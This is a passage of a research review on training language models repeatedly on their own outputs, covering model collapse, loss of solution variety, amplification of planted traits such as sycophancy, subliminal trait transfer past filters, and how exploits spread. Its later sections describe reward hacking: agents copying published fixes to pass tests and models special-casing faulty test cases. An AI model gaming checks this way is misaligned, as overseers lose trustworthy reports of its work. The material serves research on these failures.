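Results depend heavily on whether new data replace the old data or are added to them. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) trained language models of 9 to 125 million parameters on simple children's stories. They then used each model to generate a new set of stories and trained the next model from scratch. When the generated stories replaced the earlier data, error on real stories rose with each generation, and it rose faster at a sampling temperature of 0.3 than at 1.0. Error stayed level or fell when they added the new stories to the original ones and those from earlier generations.

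An accumulating data set is also larger, so Gerstgrasser and colleagues tested whether size explained the difference. Each time, they replaced the data with a purely generated set as large as the accumulated one. The models still got worse, but more slowly.

They explain the pattern with a series of linear models, each fitted to noisy outputs from the one before. With replacement, every fit adds the same amount of squared error, so after $n$ generations the error is $n$ times that of the first fit. If the generated set grows in proportion to the generation number $i$, each fit adds only $1/i$ as much, but the total still grows without limit. With accumulation, the newest data make up only $1/i$ of the training set, which reduces their contribution to the squared error to about $1/i^2$ of the first fit's. Since the sum $1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + \dots$ never exceeds 1.65, the total error stays below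 about 1.65 times that of the first fit.

| Data for each new model | Relative error after 10 generations | With unlimited generations |
|---|---|---|
| Newest outputs only | 10 | Grows without limit |
| Newest outputs only, in a growing set | 2.9 | Grows without limit |
| Original data and all outputs | At most 1.55 | At most 1.65 |

In an experiment with generated faces, the error rose slowly even when data accumulated across rounds. The faces lost details such as glasses but kept broader differences.

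These models started from random weights, so all their information about real data came from the training set. A base-reset loop also draws on the base model's pretraining, which presumably makes it more resistant to collapse under replacement. But the accumulated sets in these experiments always contained real data, so the results do not show that a reasoning loop avoids collapse if it accumulates only its own outputs.

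Later work broadly supports keeping the original data. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) cites several studies in which this kept the error bounded, and *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) finds that selecting a subset of the combined data reduces collapse further in image generators. But avoiding complete collapse is not enough for a loop that needs rare solutions. *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (2026) forecasts the risk that rare outputs fall below a chosen fraction of their original share within a limited number of rounds. The forecast allows for rare outputs recovering between rounds, which can happen in a base-reset loop that only partly fits its data.

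### What a check can prevent

The other condition for collapse is that nobody checks the generated data. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, analysed one generation of training on data that had passed an imperfect verifier. Let $p$ be the fraction of generated labels that are wrong, $\phi$ the probability that the verifier keeps a correct label, and $\psi$ the probability that it keeps a wrong one. For a simple classification problem with two classes and unlimited data, they prove that the trained model is perfectly accurate if

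$$p < p_\star = \frac{1}{1 + \psi/\phi},$$

and wrong every time if $p$ is above $p_\star$. The condition means that correct labels must outnumber wrong ones in the data that the verifier keeps. Without a verifier, the model tolerates an error rate of up to 50%. A verifier that keeps every correct label and half of the wrong ones raises the limit to 67%.

Feng and colleagues tested the idea by training small models from scratch to calculate the eigenvalues of matrices. The model that generated the training data was right to within 1% on about 20% of matrices. A new model trained on ten million of its unchecked answers was less accurate, but training on answers that a perfect verifier had accepted nearly doubled the accuracy.

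In a second experiment, they fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on an eighth of a collection of human-written news summaries and had it summarise all the articles. Llama 2 models fine-tuned on the eighth of the generated summaries closest to the human versions did better than one trained on every human summary. Llama 3 wrote better summaries itself, but the ones it selected were about as useful for training as a random selection.

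Neither experiment repeats the loop, so neither compares resetting with continuing. They also measure accuracy and word overlap with human summaries, not variety. The theorem doesn't cover the loss of correct methods, because it allows only one correct label per input. The example of the 2% method shows that a correct method can disappear even when every target is correct.

In *Lecture 7* of a course on training language models after pretraining, Lambert calls model collapse "an outdated worry". He thinks it happens mostly when a single model trains repeatedly on its own unfiltered outputs. His remedies are using human data and varied teachers, removing duplicates, and filtering strongly. Iterated SFT has a filter, but many loops use only one model and no human data, so his reassurance only partly applies to them.

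### Variety in reasoning loops

Direct measurements show that filtered reasoning loops lose variety. Wu, Li and Liu (2024), in *Progress or Regress?*, ran iterative SFT, iterative DPO and a mixture of the two on three models, starting each round from the previous round's checkpoint. Accuracy on a single attempt generally improved for four or five rounds and then levelled off or fell slightly. Llama 2 7B gained 12.3 points on GSM8K from iterative SFT. Over the same rounds, solutions became less diverse and accuracy fell on problems unlike those used in training. Because no run restarted from the base model each round, the results do not show whether doing so would have reduced these losses.

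Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *B-STaR*, tracked a continuing loop over nine rounds on MATH. Variety, measured as the proportion of different equations among a model's correct solutions, fell sharply when the filter checked only the final answer. Adding a reward model that scored each reasoning step prevented the decline. Zeng and colleagues suggest that checking only the answer tends to select similar lines of reasoning.

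The B-STaR paper also compared several loops by pass@32 and by the share of problems with at least four different correct solutions among 32 samples. From the paper's description, iterative RFT appears to continue from the last checkpoint, unlike ReST-EM. Online RFT also continues from the last checkpoint, but with shorter intervals between batches of samples. B-STaR, the paper's own method, adjusts the sampling temperature and the filter's threshold during training.

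| Mistral-7B on MATH | pass@1 | pass@32 | Four different correct solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on human solutions | 17.0% | 60.8% | 31.2% |
| ReST-EM | 22.8% | 60.0% | 33.6% |
| Iterative RFT | 24.2% | 63.4% | 38.2% |
| Online RFT | 23.0% | 57.2% | 38.2% |
| Online RFT with step scores | 23.2% | 62.6% | 39.2% |
| B-STaR (also with step scores) | 27.8% | 67.2% | 42.2% |

Online RFT gained six points on a single attempt and lost 3.6 on 32 attempts, so it became more reliable on some problems but stopped solving others even in 32 attempts. The table contains no evidence that resetting preserves variety better, since iterative RFT beat ReST-EM on all three measures. However, the last column is an imperfect measure of variety, because a model that is right more often has more correct solutions and is therefore more likely to have four different ones. The ranking also depends on the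 model. With Llama 3.1 8B and step scores, ReST-EM reached 28.2% on a single attempt at MATH, compared with 27.2% for iterative RFT.

To choose its settings, B-STaR gives each problem a score,

$$\min\left(\frac{n'}{n^*},\, 1\right)\cdot\frac{n'}{n},$$

where $n$ is the number of solutions that pass the filter, $n'$ is how many of them are both correct and different from one another, and $n^*$ is the number wanted. If $n^*$ is eight, four different correct solutions and no others score 0.5, and eight score 1. Further solutions to the same problem add nothing, so the score limits the influence of easy problems, much as a cap does.

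Before each round, the method picks the settings with the highest average score on 600 training problems. The chosen temperature rose from 0.5 in the first round to 1.1 by the fifth. With temperature adjustment alone, online RFT with step scores improved from 46.8% to 53.1% on GSM8K and from 23.2% to 25.0% on MATH. A low temperature helps a weak model find correct solutions at first, and a higher one later helps it find different solutions. This may also explain why higher temperatures hurt STaR, which used GPT-J, a much weaker model.

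Even pass@k can miss a loss of variety. The model that switches entirely to factoring still solves the same equation, so its pass@k does not fall at any $k$. ReST-EM's improvement in pass@k is therefore compatible with less varied solutions. *What pass@k Cannot Measure* (2026) reports that three measures of diversity moved in opposite directions for two post-training methods, while pass@8 and pass@32 on GSM8K showed no change beyond noise. The paper compares models after training rather than over repeated rounds, but anyone who monitors a loop by pass@k alone would face the same problem.

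## Traits passed from round to round through the data

The text that a model writes for the next round also carries its general habits, such as flattering the user, and these may grow, fade or hold steady in the next model. In experiments with unfiltered data, traits that researchers planted in a model mostly faded or held steady when each round restarted from the base model. They grew reliably only in preference training that continued from the last checkpoint. Restarting gives less protection against biases that the base model already has.

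### Why a planted trait should fade

In an invented example, a base model flatters the user in 5% of its replies, and fine-tuning on a few sycophantic examples has raised this to 80%. This seeded model writes the data for round one, and nobody filters them. Each round starts from the base model and moves it 0.8 of the way to the rate of flattery in its data. If $b$ is the base model's rate, $\tau_t$ the rate after round $t$, and $\alpha$ the fraction of the gap that a round closes, then

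$$\tau_{t+1} = b + \alpha(\tau_t - b), \qquad \text{so} \qquad \tau_t = b + \alpha^t(\tau_0 - b).$$

The sycophancy rate falls from 80% to 65%, then 53%, then 43%, and eventually approaches 5%. Each round copies the previous model imperfectly, and the error always moves the new model towards the base model. The one-problem model of the two starting points gave a steady 60% under resetting because all its targets were correct. Here the previous model writes the targets, so they are only as sycophantic as that model.

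When each round continues from the last checkpoint, the model starts round one with 80% of its replies flattering and trains on data with the same proportion. Because the two rates already match, training leaves the model's rate unchanged on average.

The rate falls much more slowly when each round fits its data more closely. With $\alpha = 0.8$, it falls to 6% after 20 rounds, but with $\alpha = 0.99$ it is still 66%. Chance also matters when the data set is small. In 30 replies sampled from the seeded model, the share of flattering ones typically differs from 80% by about seven points, compared with about one point in 1,000 replies.

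The table treats flattery as a single choice and leaves out chance. Low-temperature sampling changes the result more systematically than chance does, because it favours whatever the model already does most.

| Invented example | Seeded model | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resetting, temperature 1 | 80% | 65% | 53% | 43% | 5% |
| Continuing, temperature 1 | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
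| Resetting, temperature 0.7 | 80% | 71% | 64% | 56% | 1% |
| Continuing, temperature 0.7 | 80% | 86% | 92% | 96% | 100% |

Low-temperature sampling therefore makes the trait grow in the continuing loop but only delays its decline in the reset loop. A check that happened to reward flattery would raise the rate of flattery in both loops.

### Chains of learners and their shared prior

Research on the evolution of human language has produced a more general version of this result. People learn a language from others who learned it in the same way, a process known as iterated learning. Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, analysed a chain of idealised learners. Each one starts with a prior $P(h)$, which gives the probability of every possible language $h$ before the learner has heard anything. After hearing some utterances $d$ from the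 previous learner, it computes the posterior,

$$P(h \mid d) = \frac{P(d \mid h)\,P(h)}{P(d)},$$

picks a language at random with these probabilities, and uses it to produce utterances for the next learner.

Over many generations, the probability that a learner speaks a given language converges to that language's prior probability. To see why the prior is a resting point, suppose that one learner's language already follows it. The learner's utterances then have the overall distribution $P(d)$, and the next learner chooses language $h$ with probability

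$$\sum_d P(h \mid d)\,P(d) = \sum_d P(d \mid h)\,P(h) = P(h),$$

because the probabilities $P(d \mid h)$ sum to one. Provided that any language can eventually give way to any other, the chain approaches this distribution from every starting point. The first speaker's language influences the chain once, while the prior acts on it in every generation.

Griffiths and Kalish illustrate this with two languages that agree about half of all objects. Each learner hears one utterance, and the prior favours the first language by 60% to 40%. If speakers make mistakes 5% of the time and the chain begins with a speaker of the second language, their formulas give the next three learners a 36%, 50% and 56% chance of speaking the first. The distance from 60% shrinks by the same factor each generation, as the distance from the base rate does in the sycophancy example.

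The proof assumes that all learners share the same prior and the same methods of learning and speaking. It also assumes that each learns only from its immediate predecessor and knows how likely each language is to produce what it hears. A base-reset loop roughly satisfies the shared-prior assumption, since the base model's weights act as a common prior. A warm start violates that assumption, and with an accumulating data set, a model learns from more than one predecessor. With a filter, the model treats selected outputs as if they were typical, so the convergence result no longer applies.

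This result also requires learners to sample from the posterior. Griffiths and Kalish show that the outcome changes if learners always choose the most probable language instead, and they note that gradient descent in neural networks can be interpreted as doing this. In the same two-language example, these learners end up speaking the favoured language about 95% of the time, though its prior probability is only 60%. The figure would be the same for any prior between 50% and 95%. Such a chain still works against a planted trait that the learners' prior disfavours, but it can exaggerate a leaning they already have.

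### Seven traits over repeated rounds

In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) tested what happens to traits from round to round in actual language models. They planted seven: sycophancy, hopelessness, misanthropy, misalignment (taught through reckless financial advice), pessimism about shares in the chip company Nvidia, superstitious optimism (which they call "lucky"), and a mystical, effusive tone ("bliss").

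In the supervised experiments, Roe and colleagues first fine-tuned an initial model on a small set of examples that showed the trait. This seeded model then answered open-ended requests for advice about work, health and personal dilemmas. Roe and colleagues fine-tuned a fresh copy of the initial model on the unfiltered answers. The resulting model wrote the answers for the next cycle, which also started from the initial model.

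GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, scored each model's answers to 12 test questions from 1 to 100 for how strongly they showed the trait. If $s(M)$ is the average score of model $M$ and $M_j$ is the model from cycle $j$, a run counts as amplification when

$$\max_{j \ge 4}\,\left[s(M_j) - s(M_{\mathrm{seed}})\right] \ge 15.$$

The threshold is meant to exceed the noise in the scoring. A trait can still count as amplified fairly easily, because one high score from cycle four onwards is enough, even if the trait later disappears.

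Amplification was rare and depended on tiny changes to the set-up. The lucky trait grew when Roe and colleagues used 24 seed examples and sampled 30 or 40 answers per cycle. With 26 seed examples, it fell almost to zero by cycle six. More data made the results steadier but didn't make the traits grow. With 250 or 1,000 answers per cycle, the bliss score stayed roughly level, and in some longer runs it persisted for 20 cycles. This fits the sycophancy example, since a larger data set reduces random variation and gives each cycle more training steps, which brings $\alpha$ closer to one.

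Roe and colleagues then repeated some of the runs in which a trait had grown, changing only the random seeds. In half the repeats, they kept the original seeded model, and in the other half they trained a new one from the same number of examples.

| Trait | Grew again with the same seeded model | Grew again with a new seeded model |
|---|---|---|
| Bliss | 2 of 40 | 1 of 40 |
| Nvidia pessimism | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
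| Lucky | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Sycophancy | 5 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| Hopelessness, resetting | 20 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Hopelessness, continuing | 16 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| All runs | 43 of 170 | 1 of 170 |

The zeros in the last column offer limited reassurance, because a new seeded model often had almost none of the trait to begin with, so later cycles had nothing to amplify. The starting level was sensitive to small changes in seeding. For hopelessness, increasing the seed examples from 14 to 16 raised the seeded model's score from about 5 to about 40. Hopelessness grew again in more than half of the runs that kept the original seeded model, so chance in the later cycles does not explain all of its growth.

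A second set of experiments trained models on free-form documents instead of answers to questions. The models wrote the documents by continuing short openings, such as a headline about a science competition, and each cycle again restarted from the initial model. The trait grew in only 12 of 270 trials: five for bliss, five for Nvidia pessimism and two for misalignment. In the clearest cases, Qwen3-32B (an open model with 32 billion parameters) became more blissful or more misaligned with 30 documents per cycle, but not with 50. In some of these cases, the trait still grew after changes to the batch size and learning rate, so the growth was less fragile than in the question-and-answer experiments.

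As a trait grew, the model usually became less coherent. The model with the strongest luck trait ended up writing little except lucky emojis, and Llama-3.3-70B, seeded with hopelessness, kept repeating apologies. Roe and colleagues regard this incoherence as a natural barrier to amplification, since a developer would notice it. Sycophancy is a worrying exception. In the runs where it grew, the models became repetitive but remained fluent, and they praised users for plans such as stopping their medication.

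All of these experiments used small data sets and short, single exchanges. They also left out the filter or oracle that most training loops have, so they measured how copying affects a trait without selection for or against it.

### Preference training that continues

Traits grew much more reliably under iterative DPO. Each cycle trained the latest checkpoint further, using its own answers as the preferred ones and the initial model's as the rejected ones, as if users always liked the newest version best. With Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a much smaller model from the same family, the lucky and bliss scores rose over a wide range of settings and reached an extreme in some runs. Misanthropy rose moderately, and misalignment barely rose. Coherence scores often stayed high, although sentences became much shorter. Traits also grew when the rejected answers came from the model two cycles earlier.

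Roe and colleagues attribute the difference to the direction of the training. SFT copies the previous model, whereas DPO makes the next model more like its predecessor and less like an older one. Suppose, hypothetically, that a trait appears in 5% of answers and each round of DPO multiplies its odds by four. If each round starts from the rate the last one reached, the trait rises to 17%, 46% and 77% over three rounds. If every round restarts at 5%, the same fourfold increase in odds brings it to 17% each time.

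The experiments broadly match this. When Roe and colleagues restarted each DPO cycle from the initial model, the lucky and misanthropy traits did not grow significantly. The one exception used a constant learning rate and a large data set in each cycle, and its scores stopped rising after the second cycle. But the continuing and reset loops differed in their reference models as well as their starting weights. DPO penalises movement away from the reference, which was always the model that began the cycle, so the reference changed every cycle in the continuing loop but remained the initial model in the reset loop. A continuing loop with a fixed reference might have drifted less.

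The paper's appendices include a smaller comparison of resetting and continuing for SFT, which covers only hopelessness. The trait grew in similar circumstances with both starting points. With the original seeded model, it grew again in 20 of 30 repetitions under resetting and 16 of 30 under continuing. Roe and colleagues also ran a continuing version of the document experiment on Qwen3-4B-Instruct and found no amplification. Their advice to restart between cycles therefore has good support for DPO, but restarting made little difference in the few SFT runs that tested it. The sycophancy example also suggests that it should make little difference, since copying unfiltered data at temperature 1 doesn't push a trait upward from either starting point.

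### Biases that the base model already has

Keeping a model close to its base model does not help if the base model has the bias. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) studied the association between gender and occupation in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small pretrained model. They first trained it on 27,752 human-written biographies, with equal numbers from 28 professions. The model then wrote new biographies, which became the next round's training data. It either continued the first 30 tokens of a real biography or wrote a whole one after seeing three examples. In one version, every round started from the same fixed weights, and in the other, each round continued from the previous round's checkpoint.

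Proskurina and colleagues report that gender bias increased in all four combinations. The table gives their results for the continuing loop. The bias index reflects how much more accurately the model identifies people's professions for one gender than for the other. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Continuing loop | Human data | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
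|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias index, real openings | 13.2 | 15.8 | 15.4 | 15.9 | 20.4 | 19.4 |
| Bias index, three examples | 13.2 | 16.4 | 18.8 | 15.6 | 13.9 | 13.5 |
| MMLU, real openings | 42.1% | 42.0% | 39.5% | 35.5% | 33.8% | 32.1% |
| MMLU, three examples | 42.1% | 40.6% | 38.8% | 29.2% | 26.9% | 24.6% |

The bias index rose by almost half with real openings. With three examples, it rose for two rounds and then returned nearly to its starting level, though other measures of bias in the same runs stayed higher. Proskurina and colleagues argue that bias grows before the model shows ordinary signs of damage. The first round supports this, because the index rose by about three points while MMLU scores hardly changed. But by round five, MMLU scores had fallen by 10 points with real openings and by 17.5 points, to about the level of guessing, with three examples. They also point to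 improving perplexity, but they measured it on each round's own training data, and generated text may be easier to predict.

According to Roe and colleagues, *Bias Amplification* (Wang, Wu and others, 2025) reports a similar result for an older model, GPT-2, whose political bias grew when it was repeatedly trained on political documents it had written.

These findings are compatible with the fading of planted traits. Griffiths and Kalish's second kind of learner exaggerates what its prior already favours, and low-temperature sampling has a similar effect. Resetting to the base model should therefore protect more against habits that entered during the loop than against those learned in pretraining.

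### Traits in apparently unrelated data

A trait can also pass through training data that do not openly show it, which Cloud and others (2025) called subliminal learning. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) summarises the best-known experiment. A model instructed to love owls wrote sequences of numbers, and the researchers removed any output that referred to the trait. They then fine-tuned a second copy of the model on the remaining numbers, without that instruction. This copy named the owl as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before the fine-tuning.

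The teacher model writes the data, and the student model trains on them. Cloud and others also proved that, under certain conditions, a student that starts from the same weights as its teacher moves towards the teacher. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) describes the result as holding for one sufficiently small training step on any output of the teacher.

A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose that the teacher began with the student's weights $\theta_0$ and then changed them by a small amount $\Delta$. On a prompt $x$, this changes the teacher's outputs by about $J_x\Delta$, where the matrix $J_x$ records how sensitive the outputs are to each weight. If the student takes a small gradient step, of size $\eta$, to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's, its weights change by

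$$\delta = \eta\, J_x^{\top} J_x \Delta, \qquad \text{and} \qquad \Delta \cdot \delta = \eta\,\lVert J_x \Delta \rVert^2 \ge 0.$$

The student's change therefore never points away from the teacher's, even if $x$ is a prompt for numbers and the teacher's change concerned owls. But real fine-tuning takes many steps on sampled text, and a small movement towards the teacher may not produce the trait.

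A base-reset loop meets the condition about starting weights by design, because the teacher, which writes the data, and the student, which trains on them, both start as the base model. Resetting removes a trait from the weights, but the shared starting point means that training on the teacher's text can restore some of it, even when the text is unrelated to the trait. In a continuing loop, the student starts as a copy of the teacher, so it already has any trait the teacher has.

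Later experiments show that shared weights greatly strengthen the effect but are not necessary for it. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, fine-tuned small open Pythia and OLMo models on filtered number sequences from teachers that preferred a certain animal. They compared these students with control students trained on numbers from a teacher without the preference. The table shows how many students had a stronger preference than every control, and the median increase in those students' probability of naming the animal.

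| Teacher and student | Pythia students above all controls | Median increase | OLMo students above all controls | Median increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same pretrained model | 97% | 35.3 points | 86% | 9.6 points |
| Same random starting weights, different pretraining | 47% | 6.0 points | 37% | 2.1 points |
| Different random starting weights, same pretraining data | 16% | 1.9 points | 48% | 3.4 points |
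| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points | 37% | 2.5 points |

The top row applies to a base-reset loop, where teacher and student start from the same fully pretrained weights, not just the same random weights from before pretraining.

The effect is also fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attribute it to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which fine-tunes a model by training a small addition to its weights and leaving the original weights fixed. In their experiments, the effect was strongest when this addition was of medium size and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the surrounding text. In the best case with the default system prompt (the instructions before a conversation), a Qwen model trained on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers about favourite animals. Without that prompt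 at test time, the figure was 12.9%, close to the original 8.9%.

Tang and colleagues dispute part of this, because they found transfer in a Pythia model with 160 million parameters when they trained all its weights. Nief and colleagues used instruction-tuned models with billions of parameters, so both findings may be right for the models tested. Researchers also disagree about the mechanism. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) lists several proposals, including one in which fine-tuning gives the student a single internal direction that imitates the effect of the teacher's hidden instruction.

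Most subliminal-learning experiments cover only one round of training. If each round of training on unrelated data passed on a fifth of a trait's excess over the base rate, the 80% in the earlier example would fall to 20%, then 8%, then 6%. A trait passed on only through unrelated data should therefore fade quickly in a reset loop, unless something else in the loop reinforces it.

### What filtering and rewriting leave behind

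Filtering the data for content does not reliably stop this transfer. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) describes the standard procedure, in which a filter removes every completion that refers to the trait, explicitly or subtly, before the student trains. If the student still acquires the trait, it must be learning it from something the filter misses.

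In some models, much of the signal is in how often the teacher uses each number. Tang and colleagues recorded the frequencies of the first numbers in the teacher's sequences, then replaced every number in an ordinary model's sequences with a random draw from those frequencies. The new sequences kept none of the teacher's ordering, yet they produced 40% to 92% of the original transfer in Pythia models and 5% to 36% in OLMo models. A filter that checks one output at a time would miss this signal, because no single sequence is unusual.

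Rewriting does not reliably remove a trait either, especially if the model with the trait does the rewriting. Gisler and colleagues instructed GPT-4.1 nano to love a certain animal and had it paraphrase sentences unrelated to animals. They discarded paraphrases that contained keywords for the trait or that another model scored at 0.95 or below for faithfulness, on a scale from 0 to 1. They then fine-tuned GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 paraphrases. Compared with training on paraphrases from a neutral teacher, this raised the preference for dolphins by 19.1 points and for eagles by 11.1. The increases for elephants and wolves were under three points, and the one for owls was not statistically significant.

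The meaning of the sentences made little difference. When the dolphin-loving teacher paraphrased insults about dolphins, the student's preference for dolphins still rose by 18.1 points. Gisler and colleagues found that only about 0.3% of the accepted paraphrases had softened the insults.

Traits can pass through the data even when an independent oracle filters it for correctness. Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, tested this with a trait closer to safety. They trained one copy of Qwen3-32B to accept risks of human harm in pursuit of its goals and another to avoid them. Both copies answered the same science and reasoning questions, and Tang and Yen kept only correct answers, much as a filtered training loop would. They then fine-tuned smaller models from different base models on these answers. On ManagerBench, a test in which a model must choose between its objective and avoiding a stated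 risk to people, Qwen2.5-7B chose the safer option 58.7% of the time after learning from the cautious teacher and 31.0% after learning from the risk-accepting one.

Correct answers to ordinary questions therefore carried the trait, even between different models. The effect was weaker with teachers based on a Mistral model, and it did not appear consistently on other safety tests. To locate the signal, Tang and Yen excluded from training the roughly 2% of tokens at which the two teachers would have chosen differently. As a control, they excluded the same number of other tokens at random. The table shows the remaining difference in harm avoidance between students of the two teachers.

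| Tokens left out of training | Qwen2.5-7B | Granite-4.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.7 points | 23.5 points |
| Random tokens | 27.1 points | 26.1 points |
| Tokens where the teachers differ | 19.6 points | 9.5 points |

Leaving out these tokens reduced the difference but did not eliminate it. When another model rewrote the answers, the difference between the two sources remained, and the rewriting sometimes shifted the students' behaviour in a new direction. Later preference training made the students more cautious but did not eliminate the original teacher's influence.

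An oracle's own habits enter the data again in every round, so they may eventually matter more than those of the first model. In the sycophancy example, suppose the loop starts from the unseeded base model and the oracle's rewriting adds three percentage points to the next model's rate of flattery each time. With $\alpha = 0.8$ and resetting, the rate rises from 5% to 8%, then to 10.4%, and eventually levels off at 20%. In a continuing loop that gained the same three points per round, the rate would pass 20% in the sixth round and keep rising.

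## Wrong answers and exploits that pass the check

The planted traits in the last section mostly faded because no check rewarded them. When a wrong output passes the check, however, the loop selects it as a training target. Suppose 20% of a model's outputs are correct, and the check accepts all of these and 5% of the wrong ones. It then accepts 24% of all outputs (20% + 80% × 5%). Wrong outputs make up 4 of those 24 percentage points, so one in six accepted targets is wrong.

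If $p$ is the model's success rate and $f$ is the share of wrong outputs that pass, the wrong share of the targets is

$$\frac{f(1-p)}{p + f(1-p)}.$$

The same check therefore leaves a much larger share of wrong targets on hard problems. With $f$ at 5%, 0.6% of the targets are wrong for a problem the model solves 90% of the time, compared with 71% for a problem it solves 2% of the time. Even if the model never solves a problem, 32 attempts have an 81% chance of producing at least one wrong target.

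A cap on solutions per problem makes this worse, because it gives hard problems more weight. Suppose the training set consists of the 90% problem and the 2% problem, with 32 attempts at each. A cap of ten solutions per problem raises the share of wrong solutions in the data from about 6% to 13%.

The effect of a second round depends on why the check makes mistakes. A language-model judge that errs at random will reject most of the surviving wrong answers when it checks them again. If the next model fits its targets exactly, the share of wrong answers falls from one in six to about 1%. A program with a fixed gap, such as a missing test case, accepts the same wrong answers every time, so their share stays at one in six.

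### An exploit that always passes

An exploit is a way of passing the check without doing the intended task, and reward hacking is using exploits to earn reward. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report on Xiaomi's language models, describes a common case in software repair, where a coding agent passes the tests by finding and copying the published fix instead of working one out from the bug report.

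In an invented example, 18% of a model's outputs are sound solutions, 2% are exploits that the check accepts, and 80% are failures. Exact filtering removes the failures, leaving 90% sound solutions and 10% exploits, so exploits become five times as common in one round. In round two every output passes, so the share of exploits stays at 10%.

Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) show in *Wrong the Same Way* that the optimal policy in reinforcement learning also keeps the original ratio of exploits to sound solutions when the reward is right-or-wrong and a KL penalty holds the policy near its starting point. This is because the optimal policy multiplies the probability of every accepted output to a given prompt by the same factor.

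The ratio is constant only within each problem. In the example with the 90% and 2% problems, every output on both problems passes after exact fitting, which raises the wrong share of all passing outputs from 6% to 36%. A developer who tracks only the pooled figure could conclude that training favours exploits when it has only given hard problems more weight. Pure filtering raised the pooled share by 5.7 points in this way in the small system that Li and colleagues studied.

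### What makes an exploit spread

Graded rewards can make an exploit more common with every round. Suppose the reward is the proportion of tests passed, and that exploits receive 1 while sound solutions average 0.8 because some run too slowly. If the model fits its training data exactly in each round, the exploit's share of the rewarded outputs rises from 10% to 12% after one round, 25% after five and 51% after ten.

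Growth is much faster if a learned reward model scores the exploit above everything else and the loop trains on the best of 16 samples. If the base model produces the exploit 2% of the time, 28% of 16-sample sets contain it at least once, so it makes up 28% of the first round's targets. If the model fits those targets exactly, exploits make up more than 99% of the second round's targets. If each round instead starts again from the base model and moves it only halfway to the targets, exploits level off at 51% of the model's outputs, but by then nearly all the training targets are exploits.

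An exploit can also spread to other problems more easily than a sound solution. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) cites work by Helff and others on tasks where a model must infer a general rule from labelled examples. The trained models often just listed each example's label, which the check accepted. A model can reuse this exploit on every such problem instead of having to infer a new rule for each one.

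This kind of transfer matters most for problems that the model cannot solve properly, because there are no correct solutions to keep instead of the exploit. Suppose half the training problems are like the first example and the model cannot solve the other half. After round one, the exploit transfers to the unsolved problems with a probability of 1%. With 32 attempts per problem, 28% of those problems then yield an accepted output, and every one is an exploit. If the data set keeps one target per problem, exploits rise from 10% to 29% of the data. Restarting from the base model does not prevent this, because the base model is then trained on those targets.

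### Right answers with unsound reasoning

A check that covers only the final answer also accepts correct answers reached by bad reasoning. For example, a model might simplify 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out the two sixes, a method that fails on almost any other fraction. More test cases or a more accurate answer key would not catch this mistake, because the answer is correct.

Hints make this problem worse, as Singh and colleagues found in their preliminary experiments. This may be because a model with the answer in its prompt can copy it whatever its reasoning. Suppose that the model reasons soundly 20% of the time, and that without a hint, unsound reasoning reaches the right answer 5% of the time. One accepted solution in six is then unsound, as in the opening example. If a hint makes sound and unsound reasoning equally likely to end with the right answer, the check can't separate them, and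 80% of the accepted solutions are unsound.

A hint may also improve the reasoning, so 80% is a pessimistic estimate. But even if only half of the hinted solutions were unsound, that half would still pass the check.

### Hacking after training on honest answers

Reasoning in the training data can affect later behaviour even when every final answer is honest. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems with visible test cases, one of which was wrong. The model could pass all the tests only by "special-casing", which means writing code that returns the wrong value for that input. A system prompt told the model to pass the tests even if this required special-casing, and the model special-cased in 28% of its answers.

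Azarbal and colleagues then sampled ten answers per problem and kept only honest ones. They inspected the results by hand and removed two or three special-cased solutions that a language-model judge had missed, which left 146 training examples. After they fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on these with the encouraging prompt removed, the model special-cased significantly more often on new problems of the same kind than before fine-tuning. When they left the encouraging prompt in the training data, training on the same answers made the model special-case less.

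The reasoning before the answers seems to explain this. The model mentioned test cases in half of its reasoning traces, stated an intention to pass the tests in 32%, and noted that a test was wrong in 20%. In one example, it planned to return the first of three numbers in certain cases to satisfy a faulty test, then wrote an ordinary function that returned the largest. Training on such examples without the prompt teaches the model to think about gaming the tests when nobody has asked it to.

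When other models were trained on the same data, special-casing rose in GPT-4o but fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had started with high rates. In every model, though, removing the prompt led to more special-casing than keeping it. Because the effect also appeared in other models, it cannot depend entirely on shared starting weights, unlike some subliminal learning.

The evidence comes from one small data set and a multiple-choice version of it. Azarbal and colleagues did not run the most direct test of their explanation, which would be to train on the answers without the reasoning. They also doubt that this mechanism is why leading models hack rewards today. But iterated loops often generate outputs with one prompt and store them with another, as STaR does when it removes its hints. The generation prompt can therefore affect the next model even when the filter makes no mistakes.

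### Filtered fine-tuning and policy gradients

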